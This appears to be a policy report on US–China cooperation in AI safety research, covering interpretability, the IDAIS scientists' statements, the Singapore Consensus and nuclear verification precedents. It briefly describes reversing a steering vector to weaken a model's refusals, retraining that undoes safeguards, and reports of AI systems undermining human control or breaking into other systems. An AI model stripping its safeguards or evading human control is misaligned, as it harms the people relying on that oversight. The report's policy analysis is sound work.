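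The Federation's memo recommends that the federal government fund interpretability research through bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also recommends that government agencies work with companies and interpretability groups to find and repair weaknesses in high-stakes systems, and favour interpretable AI when they buy it. None of this requires secrecy, and the memo proposes no limits on publication or on work with Chinese researchers. The United States could therefore follow most of both organisations' advice by funding the research at home and publishing it. The two sets of recommendations would be harder to reconcile on military systems, because a published repair can show a rival where the weakness was.

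MacCarthy and Schonander take a position between those of RAND and the Center for American Progress. They suggest that the two governments exchange best practices on alignment and control, which would let each side choose what to reveal.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more investment in interpretability research, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy lists the limited interpretability of AI among the challenges that China and the United States share. Interpretability has also come up in unofficial contacts. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, members of an American group describe taking the subject to Beijing because they see interpretability as one way to keep advanced AI under human control.

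### From open-weight models to unreleased ones

The danger of a joint project depends largely on what the partners would have to show each other.

| Work | What the partners would share | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and benchmarks | Mathematics and small models made for the purpose | Little beyond what the published paper would contain |
| Interpretability of open-weight models | Methods, tried on weights that anyone can download | Ideas for better designs, and ways to weaken safeguards |
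| New alignment methods | Training procedures and data | A more useful and obedient model, for any purpose |
| Interpretability of unreleased models | Weights or records of internal computations | Knowledge of the model's abilities, and material for copying it |

A joint benchmark for interpretability would be one of the safest projects to start with. The partners could build small models whose workings they already knew, then score how well different methods recovered those workings. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST develop standard measures of interpretability, though it admits that this may be premature. Researchers still need better ways to tell whether an explanation of a model is correct, and a shared benchmark would help.

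Open-weight models offer more realistic material for joint research. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can inspect them, so cooperation doesn't require blind trust or special infrastructure. Suitable models include Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss from the United States, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models from China. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that would start by exchanging concerns and best practices and might later agree on standards for high-risk open models. The group could help researchers choose which failures to study, though it would not itself be a research programme.

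Many of the tools for joint interpretability studies already exist. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes open collections of autoencoders for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as shared research infrastructure, and adds another collection for Qwen. An American and a Chinese team could use these collections to check whether an explanation that holds for one country's model also holds for the other's.

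Even this work carries some risk. To change a model's behaviour through a feature, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction, *d*, to the model's internal state, *h*:

h′ = h + αd

Steering strengthens a feature when the coefficient α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* includes an experiment that uses steering to change whether Qwen models refuse requests. A developer could use such a method to make a model refuse dangerous requests more firmly, and a criminal could reverse the sign to weaken those refusals. The extra harm is probably small for open-weight models, because people can already remove their safeguards in other ways.

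The bigger drawback of using open-weight models is that they trail the best closed ones by a few months. The models behind the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were internal, so a joint team restricted to open weights could not have examined them. The team could still prepare methods for finding similar faults in open models once they become as capable.

Companies in either country are unlikely to let a rival examine the internals of an unreleased model. A copier could learn much more from records of a model's internal computations than from its ordinary answers, and the US government already accuses Chinese companies of using American models' answers to copy them. But a company could try a partner's method on its own model and report only whether it worked. Suppose a Chinese team used an autoencoder to find a feature in Qwen that became active when the model gave an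 answer it had internally marked as false. An American company could look for a similar feature in its own unreleased model. It would have to train a new autoencoder, because each one fits only one layer of one model, but it would need only the Chinese team's published method to do so.

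## The scientists' call for a common fund, and other institutional forms

American and Chinese researchers could start many joint projects with open-weight models and published methods. They would still need someone to fund the work, choose between projects and decide what they may publish. In September 2024 a group of senior scientists from China and the West proposed a set of international funds for research on AI safety and verification.

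### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists began the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu now at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI in 2024, runs the meetings with partners such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also keeps in touch with the Chinese participants between meetings. In March 2026 its chief executive took a delegation to Tsinghua for talks with Yao and others, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

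The scientists usually start a meeting by working on a statement, then present it to people with more power. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes sessions with senior Chinese officials and company executives in both Beijing and Shanghai. The audience in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The page describes no similar session with serving American officials, and all five meetings so far have been in Europe or China. This is a handicap for a group that wants both governments to support common research.

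Some signatories of the Venice statement work for AI companies, including Tang Jie, chief scientist of the company now called Z.ai, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. They can argue for the idea among their colleagues, but their signatures do not oblige either company to contribute.

### From red lines to research funds

The October 2023 statement was general. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces part of it, in which the scientists warned that people could easily bypass developers' safety filters and that future systems might escape human control. They called for coordinated global action on safety research and an international process for coordinating on advanced AI.

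In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" under which developers would not build AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Enforcing such a ban requires research, because nobody can enforce a rule against deceptive AI without a reliable way to detect deception.

Six months later the scientists met in Venice to discuss enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they ask governments to let their scientists work together on AI safety even while the countries compete over what AI can do. They make three proposals:

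- National safety authorities would meet through an international body and agree on how to register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies.
- Before deploying a model above an agreed level of ability, a developer would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe.
- Independent researchers around the world would develop safety techniques and ways of verifying claims about AI, with money from a series of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds".

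The rest of the plan depends on this research. If a Chinese company submitted a safety case, American officials would want to know whether its test results were accurate and whether the promised safeguards were in place. Researchers cannot yet check this reliably without exposing the company's secrets, so the scientists want the funds to pay for verification methods that protect privacy. States might later use these methods to check each other's claims, such as declarations of large training runs. The scientists also want international teams to develop the methods and try to break them.

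A wide range of governments and philanthropists would pay into the funds, which the scientists think would keep the research independent. Elsewhere in the statement, they say corporations should also help make the funds possible. That is harder to reconcile with independence, because the researchers would be building tools to check on the same companies. The funds could accept companies' money but give them no vote on how to spend it.

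IDAIS called for the funds to grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". The version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the target at a third. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting, but the archived copy of the official text has the vaguer wording. For every $100 billion of global spending on AI research and development, a third would be about $33 billion. Even 1% would be $1 billion, a hundred times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

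Useful work could start with far less, but it would need an organisation, and the scientists left most of the practical questions open. They did not say who would run the funds, how to choose projects or who would own the results. They proposed several funds, so the two governments would not have to pay into one account. A Chinese fund and an American one could each support its own country's researchers on a shared project, which both governments would probably find easier to accept.

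### What has happened to the proposal

The scientists' two later statements put less weight on common research. In Shanghai in July 2025 they pointed to growing evidence that some AI systems already try to undermine human control. They wanted developers to test and monitor their models more rigorously, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification for red lines. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around that time, according to *Special Edition*.

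The latest meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse (full statement in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The scientists say that the United States and China in particular have a responsibility to coordinate, but most of the research they request is national. Each leading AI country would build its own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Governments would fund long-term research on safeguards and help companies share good practices. The scientists also want countries to exchange warning signs of AI-enabled attacks, but they do not mention the Venice funds.

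This is closer to parallel research with exchange. Urgency may explain the change. The scientists expected attackers with very few resources to gain some state-level cyber abilities within a year, and two rival governments could easily spend longer than that negotiating the rules of a fund.

Neither IDAIS's account of the Shanghai meeting nor Tsinghua IIIS's account of the London meeting includes a pledge of money to the funds. Some governments pay for verification research through their own programmes, including the work of the team that tries to defeat Lucid Computing's tools. A Chinese laboratory has no obvious way to apply for that money.

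The Venice statement has had more influence on ideas. Bucknall and colleagues cite the meeting as a reason to consider verification as a topic for rivals to cooperate on, although four of them, including Bengio, had signed the statement. Zhang said after the meeting that many governments, including China's, had referred to IDAIS's work in making policy. Zhang is well placed to know about China but, as a founder of the series, is not neutral.

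A common fund for safety research at the United Nations would start with weak American interest and a membership that might want to spend the money on something else. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a shared framework for testing frontier models and, separately, a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism to help countries get computing power, data and skills. Many governments would probably prefer that fund to one for safety research. In the consultations before the UN's AI dialogue of July 2026, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

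Funding is still short. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026) asked who pays for public-interest research that anticipates how attackers could misuse AI in cyberspace, and concluded that current efforts fall short of the need. The scientists in London had treated such misuse as one of the two most urgent dangers.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from both countries have also agreed on a research agenda. Singapore's government organised a conference there in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries commented on a draft by a small planning committee. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides the research into three areas.

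*Risk assessment* covers how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Researchers would make tests more precise and repeatable, and build secure facilities for outside testers. Ideally, the tester could not see the model's parameters and the developer could not see the test, a double-blind arrangement that would suit rivals particularly well.

*Development* covers making a system trustworthy before release. Researchers would find better ways to specify what the system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. The suggestions include training the model on attempts to trick it, and studying "model organisms", small models deliberately given a fault, much as medical researchers study mice with an induced disease.

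*Control* covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. This includes off-switches, records of what AI agents have done, and ways to watch the wider AI market. The original agenda also included society's ability to cope with failures in this area. Bengio and colleagues made that a separate fourth area in 2026 because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased despite efforts to prevent them.

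The participants argue that rivals would benefit from sharing some of this work. A company that learned a new model could help criminals might want to warn its competitors, since an attack could harm everyone. Companies and countries might also pool records of serious incidents or compare which safety procedures had worked. But the participants think methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

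The participants cite Boeing and Airbus as competitors that share safety information. The comparison is helpful but makes cooperation in AI look easier than it is. The two aircraft makers sell to the same airlines and depend on regulators who can ground their planes, so both have strong reasons to cooperate after a crash. American and Chinese AI companies have no common regulator, and one may win customers when another's model fails. The participants' claim that no company or country benefits from an AI incident is therefore too strong. It is more convincing for disasters than for ordinary failures, because a disaster could turn the public against AI everywhere.

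The 2025 planning committee included Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT, along with Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed as individuals, as did researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The large Chinese companies were absent that year, but employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined in 2026, as did two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Neither year's participant list includes anyone from the American government's testing centre, although staff of its British, Japanese and South Korean counterparts took part both times.

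Singapore has also helped organisations from different countries work together. The secretariat for the 2026 edition combined staff from a Singaporean government agency, Beijing-based Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In 2024, Concordia AI also ran a workshop in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean organisation. Over 20 specialists from more than six countries looked for common ground on safety testing. Running experiments together is much harder than agreeing on a document, but these people now know how to work with one another.

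A research agenda also cannot make companies use the results. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. This is a fair objection to treating a research fund as the main answer to AI risk, but it applies less to verification, where the methods governments would need are still immature.

### Seven ways to run joint work

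Some alternatives to an international fund have more modest aims. For example, a statement from the Center for Data Innovation (2024) addresses universities and research laboratories as well as governments, and its priorities include removing barriers to international collaboration on the safety of open-source AI. The table compares seven institutional forms. Most proposers say little about money and even less about ownership, so many of the entries on those topics describe what the form would probably require.

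| Form | Proposer | Who pays | Who owns the results | Access to models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International fund | IDAIS | Governments and philanthropists, perhaps companies | Undecided; the funds could require open publication | Open weights are enough for a start | Two rival governments must agree on rules, and nobody is in charge |
| Joint laboratory or cluster | Bucknall and colleagues | The participating governments | The partners, under a contract | Weights on shared machines | It is slow to build and could help a rival's other AI work |
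| Links between safety institutes | Institute for Progress | Each government pays for its own institute | Each institute, with some joint reports | Unreleased models, if developers agree | The American centre also assesses Chinese models as those of an adversary |
| University partnerships | Center for Data Innovation | Universities and grant-makers | The researchers, who publish | Open weights | Academics rarely get inside the strongest models |
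| Exchanges between companies | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | The companies | Each company keeps its own | Each company tests its own models | Companies may share only what costs them little |
| Neutral host | Dong, who wants third parties to run tests | The host country, perhaps with contributions from both sides | The host, which publishes agreed results | Open weights, or closed models in a secure facility | Both sides must trust the host |
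| Parallel research with exchange | Sheehan | Each country pays for its own work | Each country, which shares what it chooses | No access across the border | Neither side can tell what the other has left out |

The main trade-off is between access and openness. Companies and safety institutes are the most likely to see the strongest unreleased models, but they have the most reason to keep their findings secret. University researchers can publish freely but usually have to work on weaker models. That limitation is acceptable for research on basic methods, but not for finding out why a company's newest agent broke into another company's systems.

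A joint laboratory could give researchers long experience of working together, which a short exchange cannot. Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998, shows how productive that can be. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a major advance that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. But the laboratory's first head later founded a Chinese AI company, and Bucknall and colleagues note that American ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry. Even if a laboratory secures its data, its staff take their skills with them when they leave. The American government would accept this transfer of skills more readily from a laboratory that works on verification than from one that trains large models.

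Ownership would matter most for work on hardware. A device that two countries relied on to check each other's data centres could be worth a lot of money. If one partner held the patent, it could charge the other for the device or refuse to supply it. An open licence would avoid this and make it easier for outsiders to look for flaws, but companies may put less effort into something they cannot sell.

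The forms can be combined. A fund could pay universities for the research, while a neutral host kept any sensitive test questions and national institutes tried the results on unreleased models. Each organisation would do what it is best placed to do, but a dispute with any one of them could hold up the rest.

### One project, from topic to publication

Suppose an international fund with an office in Singapore has $2 million for research on open-weight models. The scientists in London wanted more work on filtering dangerous biology out of training data. Bengio and colleagues call such filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filtering is difficult partly because developers train models on text in many languages, and a model might learn from Chinese text what a filter had removed from the English. A Chinese and an American team would therefore each bring something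 the other lacked.

The fund's board, with equal numbers of American and Chinese scientists and some from other countries, would choose the exact topic. It could have the teams filter out a harmless subject, such as beekeeping, so that they wouldn't have to handle dangerous material. Each government would then have 30 days to object before anyone spent money.

Next, the board would pick a university in each country from open applications. Each university would run its usual checks on foreign partners. The fund would pay the two teams separately. The contract would give both teams ownership of the results and require them to release their filters and data under an open licence.

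The American team would write the English filter and the Chinese team the Chinese one. They would train four kinds of small bilingual model: one with no filter, one with only the English filter, one with only the Chinese filter, and one with both. Then they would ask every model about beekeeping in both languages. If the models with only the English filter answered well in English and those with both filters did badly, the teams could conclude that the knowledge had come from the Chinese text, because the English text was the same in both cases.

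The computing would be cheap at first. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or a piece of one), so a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about 83 hours. If each team trained five copies of each kind to allow for chance, the 40 models would take about 3,300 chip-hours, or $10,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Small models contain little knowledge, however, and developers would want to see the result repeated with larger ones. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text would cost a hundred times as much, or about $1 million.

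The teams would then swap models and try to teach the missing subject back. The test matters because a few dozen steps of retraining can often undo other safeguards against tampering, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes. If the filters held up better, developers of open-weight models would have a good reason to adopt them.

The retraining results would also be the hardest to publish. A model that relearns beekeeping is harmless, but an easy way to restore removed knowledge might also work for biological weapons. Three reviewers, one each from the United States, China and Singapore, would have 30 days to decide whether any detail would substantially help someone undo a real filter. They could remove such details by majority vote, but not the paper's main findings. The teams would send the removed details to American and Chinese developers who filter their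 training data, because those developers would need them to improve their filters.

Neither government would have a veto over the paper. Some officials would dislike that and might refuse to let their researchers take part. But with a veto, either government could suppress a finding because it made its country's models look unsafe. The right to object at the start is a compromise that lets a government reject a topic but not a result.

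If the filters worked on beekeeping, each country could separately test the method on dangerous biology and tell the other only how well its filter worked.

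## Nuclear precedents for joint technical work between rivals

Advocates of joint US–China research on AI safety often cite nuclear weapons scientists, who have worked with rivals on subjects at least as sensitive. American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. In the 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that stop anyone from using a warhead without permission. American weapons laboratories later worked directly with their Russian counterparts for about two decades, and with their Chinese counterparts for about four years, until a spy scandal ended the programme. The United States and China have yet to fund a comparable AI safety project together.

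### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. It did not come into force for 16 years, largely because the two governments could not agree on how to verify compliance.

A country can detect a foreign test by recording the waves it sends through the earth. Seismologists calculate the explosion's magnitude from these recordings, but the same magnitude can mean different yields in different rock. A common formula is

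m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the site. Hard, cold rock carries the waves with less loss, which raises *a*. Suppose *a* was 0.4 higher at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than at the American site in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 340.

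Ringdal and Marshall (1989) report that the treaty prompted considerable research on estimating yields, and they analysed Soviet explosions going back to 1965. The Americans did not know the yield of any Soviet explosion, which they could have used to correct the formula.

The American government preferred a method called CORRTEX, while the Soviet government preferred seismic measurements. In CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole near the explosive, and instruments record how quickly the spreading shock wave crushes and shortens it. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster. This method avoids the problem of distant recordings, but foreign engineers have to bring equipment to the test site before the explosion.

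In 1987 senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to settle the dispute by experiment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At a Washington summit that December, they agreed to design one that would help them decide how to verify the treaty (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The Americans set off an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets set off one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured the yield at both sites.

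The White House announced on the day of the second explosion that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (statement in the Reagan Library, 1988). This was quick for a scientific verdict, and the government had favoured the method all along. The seismic method also did well. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from its seismic waves, close to the measurements made on the site.

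The presidents signed a new treaty protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. If a country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the protocol let the other measure it on site or from seismic stations inside the testing country. The cable used for on-site measurement sits so close to the bomb that it can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design, so the protocol let the host install a device to block them.

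The Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is two and a half times the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre. The exchange also gave the Americans their first look at Soviet yields and at rock samples from the Soviet site, which they needed to interpret other tests.

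### Locks for nuclear warheads

A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in other NATO countries. His officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, since a warhead launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on orders. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech partly meant for Moscow.

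The United States could safely do this because the general idea was useful by itself. Soviet engineers could design their own lock once they saw the point of one. They could not learn from the idea how to open an American lock or build a more powerful bomb.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why some transfers of nuclear safety technology succeed and others fail. He argues that a simple technology can be shared as a general idea, but a complex one involves practical knowledge that engineers cannot fully write down. Experts from the two countries then have to spend time together, and they need enough trust to discuss the technology without giving away weapons secrets. The technology in the first Soviet case was simple. By the 1990s it was more complex, and the United States shared much more with Russia, whose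 scientists had built close ties with Americans, than with China.

A Chinese request for help with the locks suggests that good relations between scientists are not enough. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a previous director, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. The Chinese let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home, and asked for American help with the locks. The Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was debatable, since the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers from emerging, and China already had the bomb. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

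In 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off by accident. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with locks.

RAND warns against technical cooperation with China, but it cites the locks as a reason the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest.

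### The laboratories and Russia

The 1988 experiment was the first chance for scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories to work together, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. When the Soviet Union collapsed three years later, some of them already had contacts in the other country's laboratories. Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992.

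The most urgent job was to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium from theft. The Soviet Union had relied on elite guards more than on sensors and accurate records, and some of those guards were now going unpaid. American and Russian specialists installed detectors, secured storage buildings and improved the inventory records. They also did fundamental research together, including fusion experiments powered by explosives.

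American money was essential because Russia's laboratories were nearly broke. In the 1990s the United States spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, partly through contracts with the Russian laboratories. By 1999 about half of the institutions in the region that stored material suitable for weapons had received security improvements, though the improvements covered a smaller share of their buildings.

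Relations worsened over the following years, and most of the security work stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Late that year Moscow told the Americans it would no longer accept their help protecting its nuclear material. The sensors and storage rooms remained, but the Americans lost much of their ability to check whether anyone was maintaining them.

### The laboratories and China

The programme with China was much smaller. In February 1994 a delegation from China's nuclear weapons complex toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The State Department approved scientific exchanges that July. In October Hecker took a team to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads.

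Hecker had hoped to begin with fundamental science, which both groups of scientists wanted, and to discuss warhead safety once they trusted each other, but the State Department limited the programme to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Six American agencies and White House offices supervised it. The head of the Chinese academy needed no one else's approval for scientific work with foreign institutions if it complied with Chinese law. Hecker writes that the American rules caused Los Alamos to lose the close ties it had built with the Chinese weapons scientists.

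Each country paid its own costs. Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's work with China, stresses in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that the United States sent no money to China and spent far less on the exchange than on its programme with Russia. At its peak, the China programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

After a series of workshops, the scientists began joint projects in 1997. They compared computer models that trace airborne material back to its source, which can help detect a secret nuclear test. The Americans also explained how their scientists help control nuclear exports. Eighteen people traveled 28 hours from the weapons academy's main site to Beijing to hear them.

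The main project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, real nuclear material and instruments for measuring it without damaging it. The Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Scientists from the two countries had worked together on the specifications. This was collaboration by the definitions Bucknall and colleagues use for AI. It dealt with a shared danger without involving weapon design.

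The Chinese also turned down a 1996 American proposal to jointly analyse seismic signals from mining. The aim was to avoid mistaking mine blasts for nuclear tests, but the institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the data might help someone work out the yields of those tests. That fear was reasonable, because recordings of ordinary blasts could show how well the local rock carries seismic waves, and an analyst could use that knowledge to reinterpret old recordings of Chinese explosions.

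### The Cox report

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a Chinese document containing secret information about American warheads, including the W88, the most advanced on American submarines. In 1998 the House of Representatives formed a committee of five Republicans and four Democrats, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, to investigate transfers of missile and space technology. The committee added the weapons laboratories to its inquiry that autumn. Its declassified report of May 1999 alleged that China had obtained secrets about seven types of American warhead and had deeply penetrated the laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*.

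The exchange programme had collapsed by then. A classified version of the report existed in January, and newspapers carried the spying allegations in the following weeks. Chinese institutions began postponing meetings in February, and Beijing then broke off contact with the American laboratories. In March, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker considers that too mild a description of serious security violations.

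An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed with the Cox committee that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, noting that they might improve safety and help limit the spread of weapons.

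The Cox report listed contact with laboratory scientists among China's ways of collecting information, but it did not trace a specific theft to the exchange programme. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist with long experience of Chinese laboratories, objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the report had not weighed the losses against the benefits of working together. Marco Di Capua of Livermore wrote in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start. These included background checks on Chinese visitors and counterintelligence briefings for American travellers before and after each trip. Panofsky and Di Capua both had reasons to defend the exchanges, as does Hecker, but their critics have not publicly shown that this programme leaked anything.

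The scandal also threatened the work with Russia. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for a "tourniquet" on visits by foreign scientists to the laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation* warned that such a restriction could end the cooperation. The Russian programme survived, probably because both parties in Congress saw the danger of unguarded plutonium.

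Five years later, Chinese weapons scientists were willing to resume cooperation. Their superior, General Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter from the Energy Department saying that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Hecker learned that the Cox report had hurt the Chinese scientists too. Many people in China believed it, so even relatives and friends of the country's most celebrated weapons designers wondered whether the designers had stolen their ideas.

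Cooperation continued with China's civilian nuclear institutes. American and Chinese specialists secured radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes this cooperation made material safer throughout China, but cannot say how much of the work reached the military sites. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, held unofficial talks at the centre in July (NTI 2026). The Chinese weapons academy was still working with Russia's weapons laboratories in 2020. Hecker concludes from open Russian sources that their work together has focused more on science relevant to weapons than on safety and security.

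### What carries over to AI

The 1988 experiment is a good template for research on measuring computing. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each trained a model for a day on 100 chips, while engineers from the other country used sensors to measure the electricity consumed and estimated the amount of computing from that. If each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% utilisation, each run would take about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. The visitors would learn how far off their estimate was, and the hosts would find out what else the sensors had picked up.

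The teams should test both American and Chinese chips. A method calibrated on Nvidia chips might give wrong estimates for a cluster of Huawei chips, much as a formula calibrated in Nevada gave wrong estimates for explosions in Kazakhstan. However, the dispute over mining signals suggests a risk, because a rival that knows how efficiently a Chinese chip turns electricity into computing can also better estimate past training runs at Chinese data centres.

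Seismologists could compare the on-site measurements from the nuclear experiment with their own, because instruments in other countries record a large underground explosion. An AI experiment would lack this advantage, since a secret training run produces no similar signal that a foreign laboratory can detect.

Another objection to the comparison is that states owned the nuclear laboratories, while companies own most advanced AI. In 1988 an American president could open a government test site to Soviet scientists. To open an unreleased model to Chinese researchers, a president today would have to persuade its developer or find a legal way to compel the company. Defenders of the comparison can reply that the experiment on 100 chips needs no frontier model. A university or government laboratory could buy or rent the chips. The objection is much stronger for joint work on the internals of the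 newest models, where the nuclear cases are of little help.

AI methods are also easier to copy. A stolen warhead design is of little use without nuclear material and a weapons factory, and a designer would normally want to test the result. A developer that learns a better way to train a model can try it within days on computers it already has. Defenders of the comparison can reply that nuclear scientists also had dangerous knowledge and managed the risk by choosing their subjects carefully. This argument is strong for verification, because a better measuring device does not make a bomb more powerful or a model more capable, but it is weak for alignment methods such as RLHF, which can make a model more capable.

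Ding's explanation poses a problem for advocates of joint research. The ideas that are easiest to share safely, like the warhead lock, may need only a speech or a published paper. Complex methods do require people to work together, but a rival also picks up practical knowledge that way. Hecker thinks that China's weapons scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how Americans organised research, and that China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. He tells this story partly to show that China succeeded mainly through its own efforts, but a critic could take it as a warning that even a harmless project may teach a rival how to run a better laboratory.

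That warning is probably less serious for AI today than it was for nuclear weapons in 1994. By then China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, and Hecker acknowledges that the Chinese had more to learn from a partnership. The Americans and Russians worked together as equals. Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones and publish many of their own methods, so they are technically closer to the Russians of the 1990s. But the Russian case is a poor guide in another respect, because poverty gave Russia's laboratories a strong reason to accept foreign help, while China's AI companies do not need American money.

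The experiment came 14 years after the treaty it was meant to support, and AI could change beyond recognition in a fraction of that time. Most of the delay was political, however, and only eight months passed between the summit that commissioned the experiment and the first explosion. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to AI training, so a similar experiment today would have no treaty to support. It might prove useful later in an unexpected way, as the nuclear work did when scientists who had met through a test ban helped to secure Russia's plutonium.

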